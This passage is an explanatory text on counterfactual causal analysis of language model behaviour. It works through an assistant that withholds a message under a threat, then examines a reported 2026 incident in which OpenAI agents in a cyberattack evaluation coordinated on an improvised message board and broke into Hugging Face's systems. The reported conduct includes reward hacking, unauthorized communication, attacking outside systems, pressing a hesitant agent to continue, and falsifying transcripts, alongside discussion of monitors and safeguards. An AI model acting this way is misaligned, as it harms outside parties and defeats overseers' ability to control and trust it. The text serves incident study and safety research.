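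With the threat still in place, the assistant would have passed the message on with nine out of ten new seeds. By the but-for test, the seed was therefore a cause of the missing message with probability 0.9. But this is of little practical use, because a seed's effect depends on the messages. The seed that led to a withheld message on Monday may lead to a perfect summary on Tuesday, when the messages are different.

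The company could remove the randomness by having the assistant always choose the most likely token. If the decision depends on one token, the assistant would then never withhold the message when withholding has a probability of 10%, but would always withhold it with another batch, where the probability is 60%.

Reusing the original seed doesn't guarantee the original output, because the seed fixes only the random numbers, not the arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and with it the number of requests that the server handles together in one batch. Many people had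 assumed that the cause was parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation on his blog.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can give exactly the same result every time for a given batch, but a slightly different result in a batch of another size. The manager's message could therefore go missing because of how many other people were using the same server, which is an unusual form of interference. The difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but this can happen many times in a long response. If rounding changes 1 token in 10,000, a response of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of changing somewhere.

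*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, even with random sampling turned off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares outputs across 12 runtime configurations and records the position of the first token that differs. From that token on, the model is continuing a different text, so a tiny rounding error can lead to a very different response.

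OpenAI lets developers set a seed and provides a code that helps them detect changes to its system, but warns that identical requests may still produce different outputs. To reproduce that morning's conversation exactly, the engineers would need the seed, the same software and a server whose results do not depend on batch size.

### Keeping the noise fixed

An exact replay with the threat would only reproduce what happened. The manager is asking about a run without the threat, and researchers disagree about which random draws that run should use.

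Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep them the same. Their example is a model that has named blue as its favorite color and added that it is the color of the sea. To find out what it would have written after "purple", they replace the word and require the sampler to behave exactly as it did before. An ordinary sampler does not define what that means, so they use one that does, based on the *Gumbel-max* method:

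1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program takes the logarithm of each.
2. The program draws a random number, the noise, for every token from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. It adds each token's noise to its logarithm and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.
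4. For the counterfactual, the program recalculates the probabilities after the change, adds the same noise as before and again picks the highest total. It repeats this for each later token.

Suppose the assistant's decision depends on a single token, "withhold" or "pass". The table shows two sets of noise that both lead it to withhold the message under the threat.

| Noise for "withhold" and "pass" | Totals with the threat | Totals without the threat |
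|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 0.1 | 0.20 and −0.01: withholds | −0.50 and 0.05: passes it on |
| 3.5 and 0.1 | 1.20 and −0.01: withholds | 0.50 and 0.05: withholds |

The threat made the difference in the first row but not in the second. "Withhold" is chosen when its noise exceeds the noise for "pass" by more than 2.20 with the threat, or by more than 2.94 without it. This happens in 10% of draws with the threat and 5% without it. Half of the draws that led to a withheld message with the threat would therefore have done so without it, so PN is 0.5.

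Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, which lets them recreate the noise later. Reusing only the seed would not work in the color example, because generation restarts partway through the response and the first new token would get the noise used for the first token of the original response.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does not need saved noise. It works backward from an existing text to noise that could have produced it. For each token in the text, the method draws a winning total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the model's scores to leave the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of counterfactuals with probabilities rather than a single answer. Applied to the missing message, it would again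 give 0.5.

### Reasons for fixed noise

One reason to fix the noise is that a question about a particular run seems to require it. In Pearl's account of counterfactuals, everything the change doesn't affect stays the same, and deleting a threat doesn't affect the random numbers.

Fixed noise also makes small effects visible in a single text. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. A new sentence sampled from the edited model would have differed from the old one because of the new draws, whether or not the edit had side effects. With the noise fixed, any difference comes from the edit. One original sentence dated the Louvre's founding in Paris to 1308 and credited a Bernard le Gendre. Its counterfactual put the founding in Rome in 1108 and credited Pope Hadrian, so the edit had changed more than the city. The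 edit was also incomplete, since 45.4% of the counterfactuals still placed the museum in Paris.

A third reason is a property called *counterfactual stability*. The token that the model actually produced stays the same unless the change makes some other token relatively more likely. For example, if the model produced "A" when its probability was 60%, it must also produce "A" when that probability rises to 70% and the probability of the only alternative falls to 30%. To test how similar this keeps the outputs, Chatzi and colleagues took responses to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each, and generated the rest with either the old noise or new noise. They did this twice per response, with two different models. The texts generated with the old noise were consistently closer to the original.

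The main difficulty is that a model's probabilities do not determine how a sampler uses its noise. A sampler could draw one number, u, between 0 and 1, and have the assistant withhold the message if u is below 0.10 with the threat, or above 0.95 without it. This sampler produces the same rates of 10% and 5%, but no value of u leads to a withheld message in both cases, so PN is 1. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other models of the sampler would give other counterfactuals. They justify theirs partly by precedent, since psychologists have long modeled human choice as picking the option with the highest noisy score. In such a model, if the noise for each token is independent and the probabilities have to match the language model's, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution.

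### Sampling again

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for a much simpler method. To find out what the assistant might have done without the threat, the engineers delete the threat and run it again. What it did that morning has no bearing on the answer:

P(output without the threat | what happened with the threat) = P(output without the threat)

The chance of a withheld message is then 5%, so PN is 0.95.

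Beckers argues that a language model, taken literally, is a program on a deterministic computer, with a random number generator that may take its seed from the clock. On that reading, what the assistant would have written without the threat could depend on the day of the week. He thinks nobody who asks the question means to ask about the clock, so he prefers to treat each token as a truly random draw from the model's probabilities, which is how computer scientists usually interpret programs involving chance. He argues that the Gumbel-max method fits neither reading, because it replaces the model's sampler and assumes that the model is still the same.

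If the draws are truly random, the actual run gives no information about how the assistant would have responded without the threat. Each token is drawn from a distribution that depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so removing the threat changes the distribution for every draw.

Beckers also objects to making stability a general rule. People who want to explain an output often look for a small change to the prompt that would have changed the output a lot, and a method that favors similar outputs makes such changes harder to find. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and each number is equally likely under either of two prompts. If the model picked 1 under the first prompt, stability requires that it would also have picked 1 under the second, and Beckers sees no reason for that. In another example, with three possible outcomes, the Gumbel-max method gives one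 outcome a probability of 0.65, while fresh sampling gives it 0.60, and stability does not require the extra 0.05.

Anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can use his method, while the Gumbel-max method requires access to the sampler or the model's scores.

### Why more runs cannot settle it

Both accounts predict that the assistant will withhold 10% of recommendations with the threat and 5% without it. They differ only in how a run's result with the threat relates to the same run's result without it, and no run is observed under both conditions. The table compares the two accounts for several pairs of rates, again assuming that one token decides the outcome.

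| Withheld with the threat | Withheld without it | Bounds on PN | Fixed noise | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.5 to 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the threat multiplies the risk by ten, the choice of account hardly matters. The accounts disagree most in the last row, where the threat has no effect on the rate. Suppose the engineers delete a comma instead of the threat, and every probability stays the same. With fresh sampling, there is a 90% chance that the assistant would have passed the message on without the comma. That correctly forecasts a new run, but it would be absurd to blame the comma. Anyone who uses fresh sampling to assign blame therefore needs a baseline, such as the result for a harmless paraphrase. In the running example, the threat scores 0.95 and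 the comma 0.90, a much smaller difference than 0.95 alone suggests.

Beckers treats the two methods as compatible and shows how to add stability to his own account by excluding some outcomes before sampling again. In the running example, though, if the assistant withheld the message under the threat, both outcomes remain possible without the threat, and withholding still has a probability of 5%. If the assistant passed the message on, stability rules out withholding. The average rate of withholding without the threat, over all runs, would then be 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%, but the experiment found 5%. Neither the Gumbel-max method nor plain fresh sampling produces this mismatch.

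Dawid had earlier proposed a model between the two accounts, in which some features of a case stay the same in the imagined alternative and others vary at random. For the assistant, the messages could stay the same while the random draws are new. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what to keep as "a matter of imagination rather than science", and think it depends on the purpose of the question. In their example, American states sued tobacco companies that had concealed the dangers of smoking, to recover the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had been honest, more people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more in total. The states' claim seems to require a world in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health.

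Whether to hold the random draws fixed also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to see the side effects of a change to the weights has good reason to fix them. Someone predicting how a new prompt will perform can use either method, because both give the same average. For assigning blame, it is safer to report the range from 0.5 to 1, because neither 0.5 nor 0.95 is well enough supported to report alone.

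### More likely than not

In a civil lawsuit, a court may accept that one thing caused another if this is more likely than not. A rule of thumb for such cases is that the exposure must have at least doubled the risk. This is because, when the risk ratio is above 2, the lower bound on PN is above 0.5, whatever the relation between the two potential outcomes.

The threat exactly doubles the risk, which gives PN a lower bound of exactly 0.5, just short of "more likely than not". With fixed noise, a claim against whoever wrote the threat would narrowly fail, while with fresh sampling it would easily succeed. Failure to double the risk would not show that the threat was probably harmless in this case. If the rates were 10% and 8%, for example, the ratio would be 1.25 and PN could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

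Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit against Pfizer in which more than 3,000 women claimed that its cholesterol-lowering drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish general causation, that the drug can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it did so in their own cases. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, although it was willing to consider the question for 80 milligrams. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it found that the women could not establish specific causation. The engineers' experiment is good evidence of general causation, since it shows that this threat can increase withholding, but it leaves open whether the threat caused the withholding in a particular conversation.

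Even the but-for question needs a comparator. A woman who took 80 milligrams for three years might compare this with taking no drug, taking 40 milligrams or stopping after two years. The manager could compare the threat with no threat or a milder one. The outcome also needs a time limit. Everybody dies eventually, so a court can ask only whether somebody would have died by a certain date. If the colleague would have repeated his recommendation at lunch, the threat may have caused the manager to miss it that morning but not to miss it altogether.

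### Long runs with many steps

An assistant that uses tools may take dozens of steps, and changing one of them changes what the model reads at every later step, so fixing the noise helps less as the run gets longer. Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve at the start of a story. With the same noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the later wording differed, and the story ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love instead of alone and full of regret. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if one version of a plan is a word longer than the other, the same noise no longer applies to the same decision. PN for the whole run must still lie between 0.5 and 1, but fixing the noise no longer guarantees that it equals 0.5.

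*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced. But that token may mean something different under the other prompt. Suppose the assistant chooses from a lettered menu, and option A is "archive" under the first prompt and "forward" under the second. If the assistant chose A under the first prompt, the counterfactual would make it more likely to forward under the second.

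Engineers can also look for the decisive step by stopping the run after each step and sampling the rest many times. The proportion of these continuations in which the manager never sees the message is the risk at that point. These figures are invented:

| After this step | Risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with the threat in the instructions | 10% | |
| Opens the colleague's message | 12% | +2 points |
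| Writes a note that the message is routine | 60% | +48 points |
| Archives the message | 97% | +37 points |
| Sends the manager a summary that omits it | 100% | +3 points |

The note looks decisive. With 100 continuations from each point, the standard error of the 60% is about 5 points, so an increase of 48 points is clear, but an increase of 2 could be chance. The changes add up to 90 points, the difference between the initial risk and the actual outcome. Each change compares the actual step with what the assistant would typically have done next, because the risk before a step is the average of the risks after all the steps the assistant might take.

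The answer depends on the comparator. Suppose the engineers replace the note with one calling the message important, and the risk falls from 60% to 4%, a drop of 56 points. That 4% is only 8 points below the 12% they get by letting the assistant write a new note. The replacement should be something the assistant could plausibly have written, or they will be testing how it handles strange text. Chatzi and colleagues drew their replacement tokens from the model's own likely alternatives.

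To identify the decisive step, the engineers should compare continuations after a corrected step with continuations after the original one. If they defined it as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, the first step would often qualify under fresh sampling, even if nothing was wrong with it. This is because the assistant passes the message on 90% of the time when the run is restarted from the beginning without any correction.

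The but-for test can fail in a long run. Suppose the assistant archives the message and also creates a filter that hides everything from that colleague. Either action alone would have kept the message from the manager, so by this test neither caused her to miss it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has tried to define an actual cause in a way that covers such cases, but Dawid and Musio report that he is not fully satisfied with his solution.

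Logging the steps can help more than rerunning the assistant, especially if later parts of the system don't receive the threat. Suppose one model receives the instructions and labels each message "routine" or "important". A second model receives the message and its label, but not the instructions, and either passes the message on or withholds it. The first model labels 30% of recommendations routine with the threat and 10% without it. The second model withholds 27.5% of routine messages and 2.5% of important ones. Overall, the system again withholds 10% of recommendations with the threat and 5% without it.

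Beckers argues for sampling everything again because every token depends on the prompt, but here the second model's tokens don't depend on it. Under his more general rule, a part of the system keeps its actual output if its input would have been the same. If the draws in the two models are also independent, taking the log into account can change the answer completely.

| What the log shows | Bounds on PN | Beckers's rule |
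|---|---|---|
| The label was "routine" | 0.61 to 1 | 0.88 |
| The label was "important" | 0 to 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Nothing, because nobody kept a log | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.74 |

If the first model labeled the message "important", the threat probably didn't cause the message to disappear, because the label and the second model's decision would most likely have been the same without it. If the label was "routine", the probability that the threat caused the disappearance is above one half, even at its lower bound.

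## Which causal questions does one real incident contain?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly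 available. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Four patterns of misaligned behavior contributed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- Reward hacking: agents tried to get credit for their tasks in unintended ways, such as finding the answers online.
- Persistence: they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.
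- Unauthorized communication: they shared information through channels that OpenAI had not given them.
- Adopted goals: they took on goals that other agents passed to them.

All four describe what the agents did, and nobody can directly add or remove any of them. Saying that reward hacking caused the attack is also partly circular, because the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat. The questions in the table are instead about specific changes to the models, the tasks or the evaluation.

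| Unit | Treatment | Comparator | Outcome | Published evidence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol | The agent joins the attack | Sol accounts for about 5% of the attack | Rates for both models on the same tasks, with equal budgets |
| Training run | Reward for probing the environment | The same training without that reward | Probing by the finished model | Probing rose during one training run | Several training runs of each kind |
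| Task | A version that cannot be solved | A solvable version | Agents bring the task to the board | 93% of the tasks discussed had never been solved | Both versions, assigned to agents at random |
| Whole evaluation | A shared message board | No communication | Number of agents that attack outside systems | One evaluation with a board | Several separate evaluations of each kind |
| One decision in an agent run | A go-ahead from another agent | No reply | The agent continues the attack | One agent hesitated, got a go-ahead and continued | Many continuations from that point, with and without the message |
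| Evaluation setup | Reduced safeguards | The safeguards in OpenAI's products | Agents compromise outside systems | A drop of over 100 times in a preliminary test | Rates, numbers of runs and a separate test of each safeguard |

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, as OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident. Per task, the ratio is

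(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as one of the other 700. This ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed, but the difference between the two percentages depends on that total, which OpenAI does not give. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the others. If they discussed 200, they discussed 94% and 2%.

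An association this strong is hard to dismiss. Another feature of the tasks, such as the kind of software involved, could explain all of it only if that feature were at least 47 times as common among the unsolved tasks as among the others. That means no more than about 2% of the others could have it.

It is still not an estimate of an effect, partly because "never solved" records past results rather than something anyone did to a task. A task may be unsolved because it is impossible or because it is very hard. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved ones. Either the estimate is too high, or models had previously received credit for some impossible tasks, which is possible because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent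 had obtained its answer. In either case, the unsolved tasks and the impossible tasks are not the same group.

OpenAI also does not report whether every task had the same number of agents with the same budgets. If it ran the unsolved tasks more often or for longer, those tasks had more chances to come up. The tasks were also not independent, because agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, so one request for help could start a long discussion.

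Time is another part of the explanation. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent with an impossible task can go on until its budget runs out. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, it has a 10% chance of finding it within 10 hours and a 39% chance within 50, even though it is no more inclined to look in the last hour than in the first. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board. It also found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked, so the hourly risk may have risen too.

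The extra time is one way an impossible task can lead to misbehavior, so it does not make the association misleading. But it matters for prevention, because OpenAI could shorten the runs without changing the tasks.

A direct test would randomly assign agents a solvable or unsolvable version of each task, with equal budgets and no communication. A third version could be unsolvable but allow the agent to stop and report that the task is broken. Suppose 1% of agents leave their assigned environment when the task is solvable, 12% when it is unsolvable, and 3% when it is unsolvable but they are allowed to report it. Most of the effect of impossible tasks would then depend on agents having no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI seems to expect something like this, because it is now expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

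### A rise during one training run

OpenAI also searched the internal model's training records. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their environment in ways that went beyond their tasks, and some of this probing earned a reward. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. OpenAI concludes that such rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

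The reward for probing could plausibly have caused the rise in OpenAI's curve, because reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded behavior more common. But all the points on the curve come from one training run, so they are repeated measurements of one unit. More samples at each point would make the curve more precise without showing what it would have looked like if probing had not been rewarded. A model also becomes more capable during training, which could make it better at finding things to probe even without the reward.

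Suppose the rate of probing rises from 1% to 4% in the original training run. The engineers train again from the same starting model but withhold the reward whenever an agent probes, and the rate rises from 1% to 3%. The reward would then account for 1 percentage point of the 3-point increase. With only one training run of each kind, that difference could be due to the training seed, as in the comparisons of fine-tuned models above.

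OpenAI chose to examine this training run because its model had caused trouble. A company that looks back at the training of a misbehaving model will often find some bad behavior that was increasing. To judge whether the increase helps explain the misbehavior, the company needs the same measurements from training runs that produced better-behaved models. If probing rose just as much in those runs, its increase would be a poor explanation of the attack.

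The definition of the outcome matters here too. In a similar review, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during a training run, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Measuring only the overall rate would have missed that increase.

OpenAI found these cases with automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, and it had improved the monitors to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. This is a sensible way to find cases, but to measure a trend, OpenAI also has to check that the monitors are equally accurate early and late in training. If a model starts to state its intentions more explicitly in its reasoning, the monitors may flag more cases even though its behavior has not changed.

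OpenAI has two further explanations for the unauthorized communication. First, it trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit of collaborating spread to tasks where the tool was absent. Second, an earlier improvised message board existed while the internal model was being trained, so some agents could learn that leaving messages helped. The first explanation suggests changing the collaboration training, and the second suggests isolating agents better during training. A factorial experiment could separate them by training models with and without the collaboration tool, and with and without the possibility of leaving messages. Five training runs per combination would make 20. Using smaller models would make this affordable, but the results might not carry over to a larger one.

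### Comparing the internal model with GPT-5.6 Sol

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. A model's share of an attack depends on how many of its agents were running, and OpenAI withheld the exact numbers as commercially sensitive, so we can't conclude from these shares that Sol is much safer.

The investigators' main set of transcripts covers 1,196 agents, selected because they had used the board. Of these, 1,074 ran on the internal model and 122 on Sol. The next table divides these counts by three invented splits of 20,000 agents.

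| Agents launched | Sol agents that used the board | Internal-model agents that used the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Sol, 19,000 internal | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| 2,040 Sol, 17,960 internal | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 Sol, 10,000 internal | 1.2% | 10.7% |

The same 122 transcripts could therefore mean that Sol's agents were twice as likely as the internal model's to use the board, equally likely, or about one-ninth as likely.

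The published figures allow a rough comparison of how often each model's agents joined the attack after using the board. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then 35 of the 122 Sol agents that used the board (29%) attacked, compared with 665 of the internal model's 1,074 (62%). This suggests that the internal model's agents were about twice as likely to go on to attack. However, the 5% is a rounded estimate, and a summary that Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title describes it as a share of the activity, not of the agents. The Sol agents that found the board may also have been unusual for Sol, or may have arrived when there was less of the attack left to join.

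OpenAI could make a better comparison possible without revealing how many agents it launched. Epidemiologists who study a rare disease often compare patients with a sample of people who do not have it. Here, the investigators could compare agents that used the board with a random sample of agents that never did. Suppose Sol accounts for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. The odds ratio is

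(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 0.17

Sol's agents would then have about one-sixth the odds of using the board. The investigators could publish this ratio alone. They could not calculate it from their main set of transcripts, which includes only agents that used the board. The same sample would help with other questions, such as whether agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part.

Any such ratio would compare two models that differ in many ways. The internal model is similar in size to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for greater persistence and better collaboration between agents, among other abilities. A difference in the rates would not show which part of its training was responsible.

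### When agents influence one another

Even a perfect count of runs would describe Sol's agents in an evaluation dominated by the internal model. Write Y(own, others) for an agent's outcome, where "own" is the model it runs on and "others" is the model that the rest run on. The records of the incident mostly give

Y(Sol, internal)

Somebody deciding whether a group of Sol agents would have attacked Hugging Face by themselves needs

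Y(Sol, Sol)

The two can differ because of interference between agents. Perhaps no Sol agent would have started the attack, but many would have joined once other agents had begun it.

There is plenty of evidence that the agents influenced one another. In the main analysis by Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent reported a first success. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agreed to do so only after another pressed it to keep its promise. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, so the model an agent ran on did not determine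 what it did.

If OpenAI repeated the evaluation, the share of agents on the board that joined an attack could be zero if no agent had an early success to report, or over 90% if one succeeded sooner. Treating the agents as independent ignores this and gives a precise but meaningless estimate of 58% (about 700 of 1,200), with a 95% interval from 56% to 61%.

The design effect, introduced above for repeated samples from one scenario, gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If the correlation between agents in the same evaluation is 0.1, the design effect for 1,200 agents is 1 + 1,199 × 0.1 ≈ 121. The 1,200 agents would then provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. But the 0.1 is a guess, because estimating the correlation requires several evaluations. The incident provides one case for studying how a shared board affects an evaluation, and no case without a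 board for comparison.

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, but they say they cannot be sure without further experiments. Some of the coordination may also have been wasted, since agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait.

Suppose the engineers divide 1,200 agents into 40 groups of 30, with no contact between groups and only simulated systems to attack. They give 20 groups a message board and prevent agents in the other 20 from communicating. The unit is the group, so the experiment has only 40 units, but the groups cannot influence one another.

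Barring randomly chosen agents from a common board would show how reading the board affects one agent while the others continue to use it. Barring one of the 700 attackers might have left 699 attackers, whereas preventing all communication might have left hardly any. Adding up 1,200 small effects, each estimated with the board still open, would therefore not give the effect of closing it.

Removing the agent that founded the main board might also have mattered less than its role suggests. It was not the first agent to find a way to communicate, since a smaller board had appeared about five hours earlier. Without the founder, the others might have gathered there instead. The attack went through the main board, but by a but-for test its founder may not have been necessary for the attack.

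"Removing the board" could also mean different treatments, such as erasing the messages or leaving agents no way to communicate. OpenAI had already erased an earlier board by accident on July 6, when it replaced the system where agents had been leaving messages. By July 8, agents had created new boards. Erasing the messages did little lasting good, but this is no evidence about the effect of preventing communication.

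Even whole evaluations may not be independent. On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found material earlier agents left behind and used it to gain access to OpenAI's own systems. An experiment that compares several evaluations would have to start each in a clean environment. Otherwise, the later evaluations would partly measure the effects of the earlier ones.

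### The missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards to measure the full abilities of its models. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. It reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt and *harness* (the software around a model that supplies its tools and passes on its messages) from OpenAI's products.

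This is the closest thing to an experiment in the published evidence, because OpenAI changed the setup and measured the result. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. Its technical report identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as belonging to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, in another. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show whether either change alone would be enough.

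A 100-fold reduction may mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. In the second case, if OpenAI launches 20,000 agents, it should still expect two to compromise an outside system. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 86%. With a shared message board, one success might be enough to start a larger attack. The ratio for single agents therefore does not show how much safer a whole evaluation would become.

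The result also depends on which safeguards the comparator includes. OpenAI's products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI says these would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. With all the product safeguards in place, there might have been no attack because the test of the models' abilities would not have worked. For a company that needs to run such tests, a more useful comparator keeps the filters off but adds monitoring and better isolation.

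OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is easier to check than most counterfactuals, because running a monitor on old transcripts shows what it would have flagged. If the agents had not known about the monitor, they would have acted the same way until the first alert.

It is less certain whether an alert would have stopped the attack, because that depends on how staff respond. On June 27, another security tool produced an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Researchers should therefore estimate the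 effect of monitoring together with a rule for responding to alerts.

### What the outside investigators could test

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could not query the internal model. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

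Locking the model away has an obvious security reason, but it rules out the most direct tests of several explanations. Nobody can rerun the agent that hesitated from the moment before the go-ahead to see how often it continues without one, and so estimate the probability that the go-ahead was necessary. Nobody can give the internal model and Sol the same tasks in separate environments, test the product safeguards on the internal model, or find out whether it would do something worse under other conditions, either.

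Other questions can still be studied. OpenAI can count the runs of each model, search the training records and train new models with different rewards. Researchers can experiment with Sol, although the results might not hold for the internal model. Since OpenAI kept the weights, it could later allow tests in a secure environment.

Without such tests, it is hard to settle what motivated the agents. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the attack's height. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60%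 and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

Better labels would still only describe what the agents wrote. Many of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they believed that a second check, which did not exist, would reject it. With access to the internal model, the investigators could tell some agents how the grading worked and leave others with their mistaken belief. If the informed agents submitted their answers and stopped, the belief would have been an important cause of the attack. If they went on attacking, an interest in the grader would be a poor explanation for the attack.

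METR had called for deeper access in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The investigations would examine what motivated the behavior, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the August investigation was much narrower than the kind it had proposed.

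| Access that METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Use of all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
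| Training again without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

The investigators had good material for reconstructing events but little for testing causes. They do not claim otherwise, and they list the behavior's origins in training among the questions they did not cover. Even the reconstruction had an unusual problem, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Companies should therefore keep a second record of agents' actions where the agents cannot reach it.

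In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, they want investigators to have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

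To answer causal questions, investigators also need records of cases in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Investigators can use such a collection to learn what kinds of misbehavior occur, but to learn whether a model, a reward or a missing safeguard makes them more likely, they also need to know how often the same conditions led to no incident. OpenAI already has this information for ExploitGym, in the records of the agents that never used the board.
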